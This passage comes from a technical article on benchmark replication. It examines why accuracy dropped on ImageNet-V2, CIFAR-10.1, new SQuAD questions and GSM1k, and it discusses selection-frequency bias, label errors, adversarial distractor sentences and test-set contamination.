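To check for a visible difference between the sets, Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell whether an image came from the original or the new test set. The best network was right 53.1% of the time on 800 images, which is too close to guessing to show a difference. They also trained a VGG network with about 1,000 of the new images added to its training data and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4% in two runs, compared with 84.9% without the extra images.

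These last two experiments show that any difference between the old and new images is hard for a network to learn, but they don't rule one out. The networks that had to tell the sets apart trained on only 3,200 images, and adding 1,000 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 enlarges the training set by just 2%. The new images that every model got wrong had correct labels and were recognisable to people. A small group of students did about as well on the hardest new images as on the hardest old ones.

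For ImageNet, the researchers also checked whether their manual review had made the test set harder. They had saved the list of images after every round, so they could measure a ResNet's accuracy on each version afterward. The review had raised accuracy by about 4 points, so the drop would have been larger without it.

Training against attacks didn't help either. Recht and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that it fell almost exactly on the line for the other models. Based on that line, the network's reported accuracy of 87.3% would drop to about 75% on the new images, while the 95.2% reported for Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network would drop to about 88%. The gap between the two networks would therefore grow from about 8 points to 13. This is only one network with one kind of defence, but it suggests that resistance to tiny pixel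 changes doesn't help with this kind of shift.

### Three ways to choose from the same pool

The workers' votes turned out to matter a great deal. Recht and colleagues made two more versions of the ImageNet test set from the same pool of Flickr candidates. All three versions have ten images per class, and the researchers removed incorrect images from each by hand. They differ in how the researchers used the selection frequencies:

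- MatchedFrequency, the main version, copies the spread of frequencies that the old images have in each class.
- Threshold0.7 takes images that at least 70% of the workers selected.
- TopImages takes the ten images with the highest selection frequencies in each class.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy | ResNet-50 top-1 accuracy |
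|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old validation set | 0.71 | – | – | 76.1% |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points | 63.3% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points | 72.7% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points | 78.1% |

Accuracy is about 14 points lower on MatchedFrequency than on TopImages. This gap is as large as the one between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and the similarly accurate SqueezeNet. The rule for choosing among correctly labelled images can therefore change accuracy by as much as what looks like years of progress.

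TopImages also shows the weakness in the slope argument. The slope for top-5 accuracy on this set is 0.88, and its confidence interval lies entirely below 1. Recht and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects overfitting or just scores getting close to 100%. The second explanation seems more likely, because weak models have more room to gain than strong ones on an easier test. This pushes the slope below 1, just as a harder test pushes it above 1.

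Recht and colleagues concluded from the three versions that the models had trouble with slightly harder images. In both the old and new sets, models did worse on images that fewer workers had selected. In MatchedFrequency, average accuracy on images with a selection frequency between 0.4 and 0.6 was about 20 percentage points lower than on the whole set. When the researchers used only the images that workers selected most often, accuracy returned to its original level.

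This shows that a change in difficulty could cause a 12-point drop, but not that it did. MatchedFrequency has a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old validation set, so by this measure it should be a little easier. Even among images with similar selection frequencies, accuracy was lower on the new set, by about 20 points in the middle ranges and 5 to 10 points at the two ends. Something other than the measured frequency must differ between the sets. Recht and colleagues suggest that the new images may have smaller objects, unusual poses or photo filters, but they didn't test any of these.

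The researchers suspect that small changes in how people label images are responsible. Paid students, anonymous online workers and the researchers themselves may draw the line between a clear and a doubtful picture in different places, and some ImageNet classes, such as "monitor" and "screen", have no exact boundary. CIFAR-10.2, a further replication of CIFAR-10, also drew on Tiny Images but used different annotators. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) treats both CIFAR-10 replications as distribution shifts caused by changes in how annotators filtered the images.

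The scoring rule may also exaggerate the drop on ImageNet, because it accepts only one label per image. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 networks and found that their top-1 accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2. The gap shrank noticeably when any valid label counted as correct, and the study attributes most of the drop to the single-label rule. The top-5 results suggest that the rule doesn't explain the whole drop. Average top-5 accuracy fell by 8.2 points, even though a network that recognises a second object in a picture will often still have the labelled one among its five best guesses.

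Another possibility is that the selection frequencies matched less closely than they appeared to. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argues that a statistical bias in the replication left the new images with lower true selection frequencies than the old ones.

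## How much of the ImageNet drop came from the replication itself

Recht and colleagues matched their new ImageNet images to the old ones on selection frequency, but about ten votes per image give only a rough estimate of it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues argue that the error in these estimates made the new images harder and explains most of the 12-point drop.

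### Matching on a noisy measurement

Suppose seven out of ten annotators select a picture. Its true selection frequency, the share of a very large group of annotators who would select it, might be 0.6 or 0.8. Which is more likely depends partly on where the picture came from. ImageNet's organisers had already removed most doubtful pictures from their set, while the Flickr candidates still included many. A Flickr picture with seven votes is therefore more likely than an ImageNet one to be a doubtful picture that got that many votes by chance, and matching pairs it with an ImageNet picture that is probably clearer.

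Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. The chosen coins match pile A on those ten flips, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails. The first ten flips can't reveal the problem because they were used to choose the coins. The selection frequencies that Recht and colleagues reported, 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the old, have the same weakness, because they calculated the new images' frequency from the same votes they had used to choose those images.

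To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the true selection frequency $s$ follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ for the Flickr candidates and $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ for ImageNet. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the mean selection frequency is 0.50 for the Flickr candidates and 0.60 for ImageNet.

If the true frequencies were known, each Flickr image should be kept with a probability proportional to a weight equal to the ratio of the two curves, here $2s$. With ten annotators, only the number of votes $k$ is available, and the weight becomes $(k+2)/7$. An image with true frequency $s$ gets $10s$ votes on average, so its average weight is $(10s+2)/7$. For a very doubtful image with $s=0.1$, the weight is 0.43 instead of 0.20. For a clear image with $s=0.9$, it is 1.57 instead of 1.80, so the replica ends up with too many doubtful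 images and too few clear ones.

For $n$ annotators, the true frequencies in the replica follow a mixture of the two original distributions:

$$p_{\text{replica}}(s)=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With ten annotators, the replica's mean is $\frac{10}{14}\times0.60+\frac{4}{14}\times0.50=0.571$. With 40, it is 0.591. In both cases, the votes used for matching would still average 0.60, the same as ImageNet. More annotators make the bias smaller, but no finite number removes it. The real distributions have other shapes, so the model shows how the bias arises but not how large it was in ImageNet-V2.

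### New votes on the same images

New votes can reveal the bias, as more flips would for the coins. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 votes for every ImageNet-V2 image and for a subset of the old validation images. Each annotator saw a grid of 48 pictures for one class, with ten old images, ten new ones, 22 other Flickr pictures and six from other classes. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was 4.5 points behind, although it had earlier appeared to be two points ahead.

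Both averages are well above the earlier 71% and 73%, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid annotators about twice as much, accepted only those with at least 95% of their past tasks approved, and used grids with more pictures that really showed the class. These changes should affect old and new images about equally, because the annotators couldn't tell which set a picture came from.

To rule out the changes as the cause, Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the bias in the original votes. They first repeated the matching with fewer annotators. The accuracy gap grew from about 12 points with ten annotators to 14 with five, as expected if noise in the votes makes the chosen images harder.

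They then used five votes per image for the matching and held out the rest to check the result. The matching votes gave the replica an average selection frequency of 0.71, the same as ImageNet's, but the held-out votes gave 0.69. In a final test, they removed candidates supported by fewer than two of four held-out votes, then matched as before. The resulting set had nearly the same frequency on the matching votes, but models scored about three points higher on it. With perfect matching, removing doubtful candidates beforehand should have made no difference.

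The original votes confirm that the bias exists but are too few to measure its full effect on accuracy, so that estimate depends on the new votes.

### Three estimates of the corrected gap

The quantity to estimate is a model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. If $g(s)$ is the model's accuracy on new images with frequency $s$, and $p_1(s)$ is the distribution of frequencies in the old set, this adjusted accuracy is

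$$A=\int_0^1 g(s)\,p_1(s)\,ds$$

Suppose a model classifies 50% of doubtful new images and 80% of clear ones correctly, and half of the new images are doubtful. Its accuracy on the new set is 65%. If only 30% of the old images are doubtful, reweighting the new images to match that mix raises its accuracy to 71%, so the difference in mix accounts for six percentage points of the model's drop.

**Simple reweighting** uses the observed share of the 40 votes in place of the true frequency. This raises average accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 6.0 points, reducing the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because 40 votes give only an estimate of the true frequency, the method repeats the original matching error on a smaller scale and probably corrects too little.

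The **jackknife**, a standard statistical tool, estimates how much of that error is left. It leaves out one annotator at a time and recalculates the adjusted accuracy. If $\hat A_n$ is the estimate from $n$ annotators and $\bar A_{n-1}$ is the average of the estimates with one left out, the estimated bias is

$$b=(n-1)\big(\bar A_{n-1}-\hat A_n\big)$$

The jackknife works when the bias is proportional to $1/n$. Removing one annotator changes a bias of $c/n$ by $c/(n(n-1))$, and multiplying that change by $n-1$ recovers $c/n$. The jackknife lowers the gap from 5.7 to 4.6 points. This 1.1-point correction is the average change from omitting one annotator, about 0.03 points, multiplied by 39, so any error in that average is also multiplied by 39. Engstrom and colleagues found that the bias is only approximately proportional to $1/n$. As annotators were added, the adjusted accuracy rose slightly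 faster than exact proportionality would imply, which suggests that the jackknife still corrects too little.

The **parametric model** describes the true frequencies directly. Engstrom and colleagues assumed that the frequencies in each set follow a mixture of three beta distributions, and that an image with frequency $s$ gets each of its votes independently with probability $s$. They chose the mixtures that made the observed votes most likely, then fitted a smooth curve for $g(s)$ to the classifiers' results and calculated the integral. The remaining gap was 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

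| Method | Main assumption | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | The original matching worked | 11.7 points |
| Simple reweighting | 40 votes give the exact frequency | 5.7 points |
| Jackknife | Bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ | 4.6 points |
| Parametric model | The fitted curves and independent votes describe the data | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last estimate, selection frequency explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The three corrections all use the same new votes, so their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in those votes. However, the jackknife and the parametric model reach similar answers from different assumptions. Even simple reweighting, which needs the fewest assumptions, removes about half of the gap. The ± 1.5 covers sampling error but not the risk that the curves have the wrong shape. Engstrom and colleagues varied the number of parameters and found that the result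 changed little.

The true remaining gap could be smaller than 3.6 points. Some annotators accept almost anything and others reject a lot, which adds noise that the model leaves out. Two different crowds had also approved the old images, one when ImageNet's organisers chose them and the other during the replication, but only the second crowd had approved the new images. If the crowds had slightly different standards, the new images might have failed the first crowd's. Engstrom and colleagues expect both effects to account for more of the drop but could not measure them.

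### A slope of about one

The correction also weakens Recht and colleagues' argument against adaptive overfitting, which was based on a slope above 1. When Engstrom and colleagues fitted new accuracy against old, they got a slope of 1.13 ± 0.05 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it.

A slope of 1 would mean that later models kept their whole lead on the new images, so the corrected result is no evidence that overfitting grew. But it no longer rules out a small increase. If the slope were 0.92, the lower end of the range, PNASNet's 26.4-point lead over AlexNet on the old images would shrink to about 24.3 points on new images of equal difficulty. Tuning to the old test set could then account for about two points of the original lead.

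The correction reduces how much of the drop could come from overfitting that raised every model's old score equally. This kind of overfitting doesn't show up in the slope, but the size of the gap limits it. Before the correction, it could in principle have caused the whole drop of nearly 12 points. Now about five points is a reasonable upper limit, unless the new images are easier than the old ones in some way that selection frequency doesn't measure. Engstrom and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining 3.6 points came from overfitting and how much from other differences between the two sets.

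### An artefact or a weakness in the models

This work changes the explanation for the low scores on ImageNet-V2 but leaves the scores unchanged. ResNet-50 still classifies 63.3% of the images correctly, and someone whose photographs resemble that set should expect about the same accuracy.

On new images as difficult as the original ImageNet images, the estimated loss of accuracy is about four points instead of twelve, which is fairly reassuring for researchers who want to know whether accuracy carries over to such images. For developers, it is more useful to know how much accuracy depends on image difficulty. The replication's images were harder than the originals, which lowered accuracy by about eight points, but ten votes per image did not reveal the difference. Few people who collect photographs for a real application will measure difficulty even that carefully.

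"Brittleness" is still a doubtful name for this drop in accuracy. A change of one grey level can make a network misclassify an image when a person sees no change, but people were also less sure about the ImageNet-V2 images, as the 40 votes show. Some loss of accuracy on harder images is reasonable. The models would have a particular weakness if they lost much more accuracy than people do on the same pictures. Selection frequencies can't be used to test this, because ticking the pictures that show a throne is much easier than naming one of 1,000 classes.

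### Images with several valid labels

Besides selection frequency, another possible explanation is the single-label rule, under which a network gets no credit for answering "keyboard" when a photo of a desk is labelled "mouse". *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, by Esla Timothy Anzaku and colleagues, attributes most of the drop to this rule. They found more than one valid label on about 48% of ImageNet-V2 images but only 16% of the original ImageNet images.

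When they accepted any valid label, the gap ranged from 0 to 11 points across 315 networks, and 78 networks had a gap below one point. They also tested whether each network ranked all of an image's labels at the top, then grouped the images by number of labels and averaged the groups' results. The gap on this measure was 0 to 6 points. It isn't directly comparable with the original drop, because each group counts equally even though most images have one label.

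The comparison has a serious flaw because the labels for the two sets came from different relabelling projects. The number of labels an image gets depends heavily on the instructions. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the old validation set alone, earlier projects and a new one found several labels on anywhere from 11.0% to 33.3% of images. A network can more easily give an accepted answer when more labels are accepted per image. If the ImageNet-V2 project accepted more, the gap would shrink for that reason alone.

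In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues examined 1,000 images from each set. They found several labels on 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones, a difference of 4.4 points instead of 32. The sampling error on that difference is about four points either way. It is also unclear which version of ImageNet-V2 they used.

How much of the drop this explanation accounts for depends on which figure is used. Suppose top-1 accuracy is 30 points lower on images with several labels. If these images were 32 percentage points more common in the replicated test set, overall accuracy would fall by 9.6 points, nearly the whole drop, but if they were 4.4 points more common, it would fall by 1.3.

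Anzaku and colleagues also go beyond their results when they conclude that networks do at least as well on ImageNet-V2 as on the original images. Most networks still did worse on ImageNet-V2 even when any valid label counted as correct. Among images with the same number of labels, networks usually ranked the full set of labels less well on the new images, so the number of labels can't fully explain the drop.

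### Wrong labels

A correct prediction also counts as an error when the label is wrong. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the whole ImageNet validation set and draw a box around every object that a viewer would notice at once. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that showed none of the 1,000 classes. The annotators were not experts on fine distinctions between animal species, and they could consult suggestions from several models, which may have influenced them.

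Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of label errors in ImageNet-V2 from images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer. This shared answer disagreed with the new, corrected labels 4.74% of the time on the old images, and with the existing labels 11.15% of the time on ImageNet-V2. They treat the excess as label errors, which comes to at least 436 of the 10,000 images.

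These percentages compare corrected ImageNet labels with uncorrected ImageNet-V2 labels, so they don't show that ImageNet-V2 has more than twice as many label errors. The 4.74% mostly measures how often both models are wrong on the same image. A fair comparison would apply the same test to ImageNet's original labels. The existing ImageNet-V2 labels also allow only one class per image, so the models may have correctly named a second object in some of the 436 images.

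*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives overall error rates that can be compared more directly. In an earlier human relabelling by Anzaku's group, 11.9% of ImageNet-V2 labels were wrong. For the old validation set, the figure is 11.1% by Volkov and colleagues' labels and 15.7% by ReaL, a 2020 relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The ImageNet-V2 relabelling followed a procedure like ReaL's, so 15.7% is probably the better comparison. These figures don't clearly show a higher share of wrong labels in ImageNet-V2 than in the old set.

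Wrong labels may still lower scores more on the new set than on the old one. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and picked out the images that all of them got wrong. ImageNet-V2 had 726 such images, 67% of them with wrong labels, and the old validation set had 1,892, 61% of them with wrong labels. Images that were both mislabelled and missed by every classifier therefore made up about 4.8% of the new set but only 2.3% of the old one, or 2.6% by ReaL's labels. This lowers all 66 classifiers' scores on the new set by roughly two points relative to the old one.

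One possible reason is that networks learn ImageNet's mistakes along with its correct labels. EVA-02 is a large network trained on those labels. In Volkov and colleagues' test, which leaves out images with no valid class, it scored 91.33% against the original labels and 91.38% against the corrected ones. Their detailed results imply that it gave the old, wrong answer on at least a third of the test's 4,150 mislabelled images. GPT-5.4, which people use without first training it on ImageNet's labels, gained 5.1 points from the corrections. If the new set's annotators made different mistakes, a network that had learned the old ones would not benefit from them on the new set, and part of the drop would come from having learned one group's labelling habits. This explanation remains a guess, because the two sets' corrected labels come from different projects.

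Wrong labels don't account for all the difficulty either, because some correctly labelled images of a single class are hard for many kinds of model. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified each of 2,061 ImageNet-V2 images, and human relabelling confirmed that 265 of these showed only the labelled class. Guo tested 36 other models on those 265 images, and they averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 72% on the whole set.

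### Counting the same points twice

These explanations partly describe the same images, so their estimates would add up to more than the whole drop. For example, few annotators would select a picture of a screw labelled "nail" as a nail, so its selection frequency is low. A relabelling project would also mark the label as wrong, and a score that accepts any valid label would count "screw" as correct, so the same error could count towards all three estimates.

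Wrong labels and selection frequency probably overlap most, because annotators tend to reject mislabelled pictures. In the examples that Engstrom and colleagues printed, some of the pictures that no annotator selected looked mislabelled. The extra two points from mislabelled images that every classifier misses are therefore likely to be part of the 8.1 points that selection frequency explains.

Selection frequency accounts for less of the difficulty of images with several valid labels. Annotators were instructed to select a picture if it contained the object, regardless of what else was in the scene. A photo of a tidy desk labelled "mouse" can therefore have a high selection frequency, even though a network may answer "keyboard". Such images could explain some of the remaining 3.6 points. But annotators may also overlook a mouse that is small and half hidden, and then selection frequency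 already accounts for the error.

Accepting any valid label also means models are no longer penalized for many errors in the original labels, so the smaller gap that Anzaku and colleagues report combines both effects. To separate them, one team would have to relabel both test sets under the same instructions and collect new votes on every image. Researchers could then compare accuracy on old and new images with correct original labels and the same selection frequency and number of labels, to check for a drop that these factors don't explain.

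Harder images are currently the best-supported explanation for the drop, because Engstrom and colleagues measured both sets in the same grids with the same annotators. Wrong labels and crowded scenes may partly explain why those images are hard.

### The drop on CIFAR-10

Not every replication drop should be blamed on noisy votes. Typical networks lost around eight points on CIFAR-10.1, even though Recht and colleagues didn't use vote counts to choose its images. CIFAR-10's ten classes are also much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's, and Guo reports that only 0.8% of the original test labels differ from the most common answer among about 50 people.

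The researcher who picked the new images may still have chosen harder ones than the original students did. If the new images were instead a different kind of picture, training on some of them should improve accuracy on the rest. Recht and colleagues saw almost no gain, but they tested on only 1,011 images each time, so the result is uncertain by about two points either way.

Shangyun Lu and colleagues, whom *Accuracy on the Line* credits with CIFAR-10.2, took up the question in *Harder or Different?* (2020). A second new test set with different annotators helps because a drop caused by one researcher's choice of images should change when someone else chooses them. It can't show whether both groups chose harder images than the original students did. Testing that would require the same people to judge images from all three sets, as Engstrom and colleagues' annotators did for ImageNet.

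## The same tests on reading comprehension

Two of these tests also work on text. An experimenter can add words chosen to cause an error, or collect new questions by the original procedure. On SQuAD, added sentences cut the average F1 score of 16 models by more than half, while a new set of Wikipedia questions lowered scores by about 1.5 points.

### How a model picks an answer

Both experiments include BiDAF, a neural network from 2016. It gives every word in the passage two scores, one for being the first word of the answer and one for being the last. A softmax turns each set of scores into probabilities, so the network works as two classifiers whose categories are word positions. A passage of 120 words has 7,260 possible answer spans, but the network chooses among them using only 240 scores.

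Suppose the passage is "The bridge opened in May 1932 after nine years of work", and the question is when the bridge opened. The network gives "in" a 50% chance of being the first word of the answer, "May" a 40% chance of being the first, and "1932" an 80% chance of being the last. The span "in May 1932" gets $0.5\times0.8=0.40$ and "May 1932" gets 0.32, so the network returns "in May 1932". If the reference answer is "May 1932", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so the answer scores 80 on F1 and 0 on exact match. When a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts.

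### Sentences that mislead models

A photograph still shows the same thing after a tiny change to its pixels, but changing one word of a passage can change the answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, therefore left the passage alone and added a sentence at the end. Suppose a passage says that Maria Lund designed a city's northern tunnel, and the question is "Which engineer designed the northern tunnel?" Their main method, AddSent, would work like this:

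1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "northern" becomes "southern".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the right one. It has one ready for each of 26 types, and for a person it uses "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The engineer Jeff Dean designed the southern tunnel."
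4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The right answer is still Maria Lund, because the new sentence is about a different tunnel. A model that looks for a person's name near "engineer", "designed" and "tunnel" may choose Jeff Dean instead. AddSent tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder method, AddOneSent, adds one approved version at random without running the model.

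AddAny builds a sequence of ten words without regard to grammar. It starts with random common words and goes through them repeatedly. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, then keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected F1 score. This can take thousands of queries per question and requires access to the model's probabilities. The result is gibberish, so it doesn't contradict the right answer. AddCommon runs the same search but tries only common words.

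Jia and Liang measured F1 on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. They ran the word searches on only four models, two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM.

| Who answered | Original passage | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 published models, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | – | – |
| BiDAF and Match-LSTM, average | 75.7 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 46.1 | 6.7 |
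| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | – | – |

The best model scored only 46.6 under AddSent. Crowdworkers lost 13.1 points, but that overstates how much the added sentences confused them. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, and people shown several versions would make careless mistakes on some of them. AddOneSent avoids this problem, and people lost only 3.4 points on it. The models' losses aren't inflated this way, because a model always gives the same answer to the same text.

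Models and people also made errors for different reasons. When AddSent turned a model's right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the sentences that had fooled BiDAF and found that only one contradicted the right answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

The models seem to have relied heavily on matching words. The stronger version of BiDAF tended to still answer correctly when the question shared an exact phrase with the passage. A four-word match occurred in 41.5% of the questions it still got right and 21.0% of those it now got wrong. It also did better on short questions, probably because changing one word of a short question leaves the new sentence with little in common with the question.

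This is nearly the opposite of the weakness in image classifiers. A network that classifies a panda as a gibbon after a change of one grey level is too sensitive to a change that doesn't matter. BiDAF is not sensitive enough, since it treats a sentence about the southern tunnel as if it were about the northern one. The added sentence is also a large change that any reader would notice, so a drop of 39 F1 points can't be compared with robust accuracy under a pixel budget.

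As with images, an attack tuned closely to one model transfers less well. AddAny's word strings reduced the F1 score of the model they were made for to between 2.7 and 11.7. The other three models scored between 25.0 and 60.9 when given the same strings. AddSent's sentences transferred better, and those chosen to fool one model were harder for the others than sentences picked at random.

### Training on the misleading sentences

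Paying people to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang used the uncorrected sentences from step 3. They trained one BiDAF network on the original data and another on the original data plus passages with these sentences added.

| Test | Ordinary training | With misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
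| AddSent with new fake answers, at the start of the passage | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The second network had almost recovered on AddSent, but it did nearly as badly as the first when the added sentence moved to the start of the passage and named Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and a short list of answers. The test changed both features at once, so it can't show which shortcut mattered more. A network that had learned to check which tunnel a sentence describes would have handled both changes.

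Later researchers tried to remove such shortcuts by varying the sentences. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes AddSent-Diverse, a successor made for this purpose. *Seirênes* (2026) trains language models on distractions that change during training.

### New questions from the old procedure

Miller and colleagues collected new SQuAD questions the way Recht and colleagues had collected new images. They drew 48 unused articles from the original list of 10,000 and used the versions from around June 2016, when SQuAD appeared. Crowdworkers wrote and answered questions with the original interface and instructions, for the original pay adjusted for inflation. The main difference was that each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

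They also made three test sets from other sources: New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Passage lengths in all four sets matched those in SQuAD. They then ran more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard.

| New test set | Texts | Questions | Average model drop in F1 | Human drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
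| Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The human participants were the graduate students and postdocs on the team. Each practised on 500 training questions with the answers available, and together they answered about 1,000 questions from each set. Their baseline score of 95.1 comes from SQuAD's public development questions because the test questions are secret.

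The Wikipedia result is good evidence against adaptive overfitting, for the same reason as on ImageNet. Later models' scores did not level off on the new questions, and a line with a slope of 0.92 fits the old and new scores almost perfectly. The overall drop of 1.5 points is also too small for much overfitting under the three-part split that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet, unless the new questions were easier and offset its effect. The human scores suggest that they were slightly harder.

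A slope below 1 could mean mild overfitting, but a likelier cause is some inconsistency in the new reference answers, which would lower the highest scores most. XLNet, the top model, led an early version of BiDAF by 17.9 points on the old questions and by 15.8 on the new ones. Overfitting is the less likely cause because XLNet's score fell by 2.7 points, the same as the human score, and the people had not been tuned to the test.

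ImageNet-V2 produced a drop of nearly 12 points, most of which Engstrom and colleagues later traced to noisy votes used to choose the images. For SQuAD, workers write the questions and nobody selects them by how many people agree, which probably explains much of the contrast. Miller and colleagues also had the original software and could recover Wikipedia as it stood in 2016, whereas Recht and colleagues used photographs from later years.

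Model scores fell far more when the text came from a new source than when the procedure was repeated on the original source. All four sets were made with the same procedure, so the larger drop probably comes from the text itself and the questions it prompted. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets had more difficult types of answer, sentence structures that matched the questions less well, or questions that needed more reasoning. These differences explained little of the drop. Human scores fell only slightly, so it is also unlikely that the questions had become unclear.

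Better models usually lost less on the Amazon reviews. BERT-Large, from 2018, lost 11.9 points, compared with 21.0 for the early BiDAF model. XLNet was an exception on the New York Times articles, losing nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match. Replacing unusual punctuation did not prevent the drop, and the cause is unknown. Extra training data helped some models but not most. Among models trained on six question-answering datasets, the best beat every model trained only on SQuAD on the Reddit and Amazon tests, but many others showed little or no gain in robustness.

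### A replica of a mathematics test

Current language models write out an answer word by word instead of pointing to a span of text, but a program can still mark the final answer right or wrong, so researchers can repeat the replication experiment. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did so for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They modelled their work on the ImageNet replication and called their new test GSM1k.

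Paid workers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with a requested number of steps, without help from a language model. Other workers solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem for which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all checks. The team kept 1,205 of these to roughly match the size of the answers in GSM8K, because models struggle with bigger numbers.

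They also tested whether the two sets were equally hard. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, but a sample this small could hide a modest difference. A comparison using GPT-2, which is too old to have been trained on GSM8K, is even weaker evidence, because GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

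The most convincing sign that the two tests are equally difficult is that many of the strongest models of 2024 scored about the same on both. The table gives accuracy with the standard prompt, and its last column gives the gap with a second prompt that used different worked examples.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points | Gap with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
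| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The gap for a single model is not very reliable. When accuracy is near 50%, sampling alone gives the gap a standard error of about two points, and changing the prompt moved Llama 3's gap by almost four points. The pattern within model families is stronger evidence. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems, with Mistral Large the main exception.

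On ImageNet, every model lost accuracy, which suggested a difference between the old and new images. On the new math problems, some models lost up to eight points and others lost none, so a harder test can't be the explanation. Something about how particular developers trained or chose their models must have raised their GSM8K scores. The affected models could still solve new problems, and Phi-2 got half of them right.

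Later tests often change old questions instead of commissioning new ones. *GSM-SEM* (2026) uses software to rework GSM8K problems. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 2.8% to 12.2%, and Grok 3's by 1.1% to 14.0%, depending on how strictly the researchers filtered the new versions. A drop that varies this much with the filter is hard to interpret as a measure of overfitting, because some filters may select harder problems.

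*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran a similar test on 89 programming tasks. After small changes to the requirements or starting code, the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. This suggests that the models relied partly on familiarity with the original tasks, but it doesn't prove it, because the changes may have made the tasks harder and nobody reported how programmers did on both versions.

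### When a model has seen the questions

The image networks in the replication studies had not trained on the test images, so a drop in accuracy had to come from the new images, from tuning or from chance. Language models train on huge collections of web text that may contain the test questions and their answers. A model trained on those questions can score lower on new ones because its training text did not include them.

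Suppose a share $\ell$ of the old questions leaked into training and the model now answers all of those correctly. If its accuracy on unseen questions is $a$, its old score is $\ell+(1-\ell)a$. On new questions of equal difficulty it scores $a$, so the drop is

$$\ell+(1-\ell)a-a=\ell(1-a)$$

With 40% of the questions leaked, a model that can solve 70% of new problems drops by 12 points, while one that can solve 95% drops by 2. A strong model can therefore show almost no drop even if many questions leaked, because it would have solved most of them anyway. The small gaps for GPT-4o and similar models are good evidence that they can solve such problems, but weak evidence that they had never seen GSM8K.

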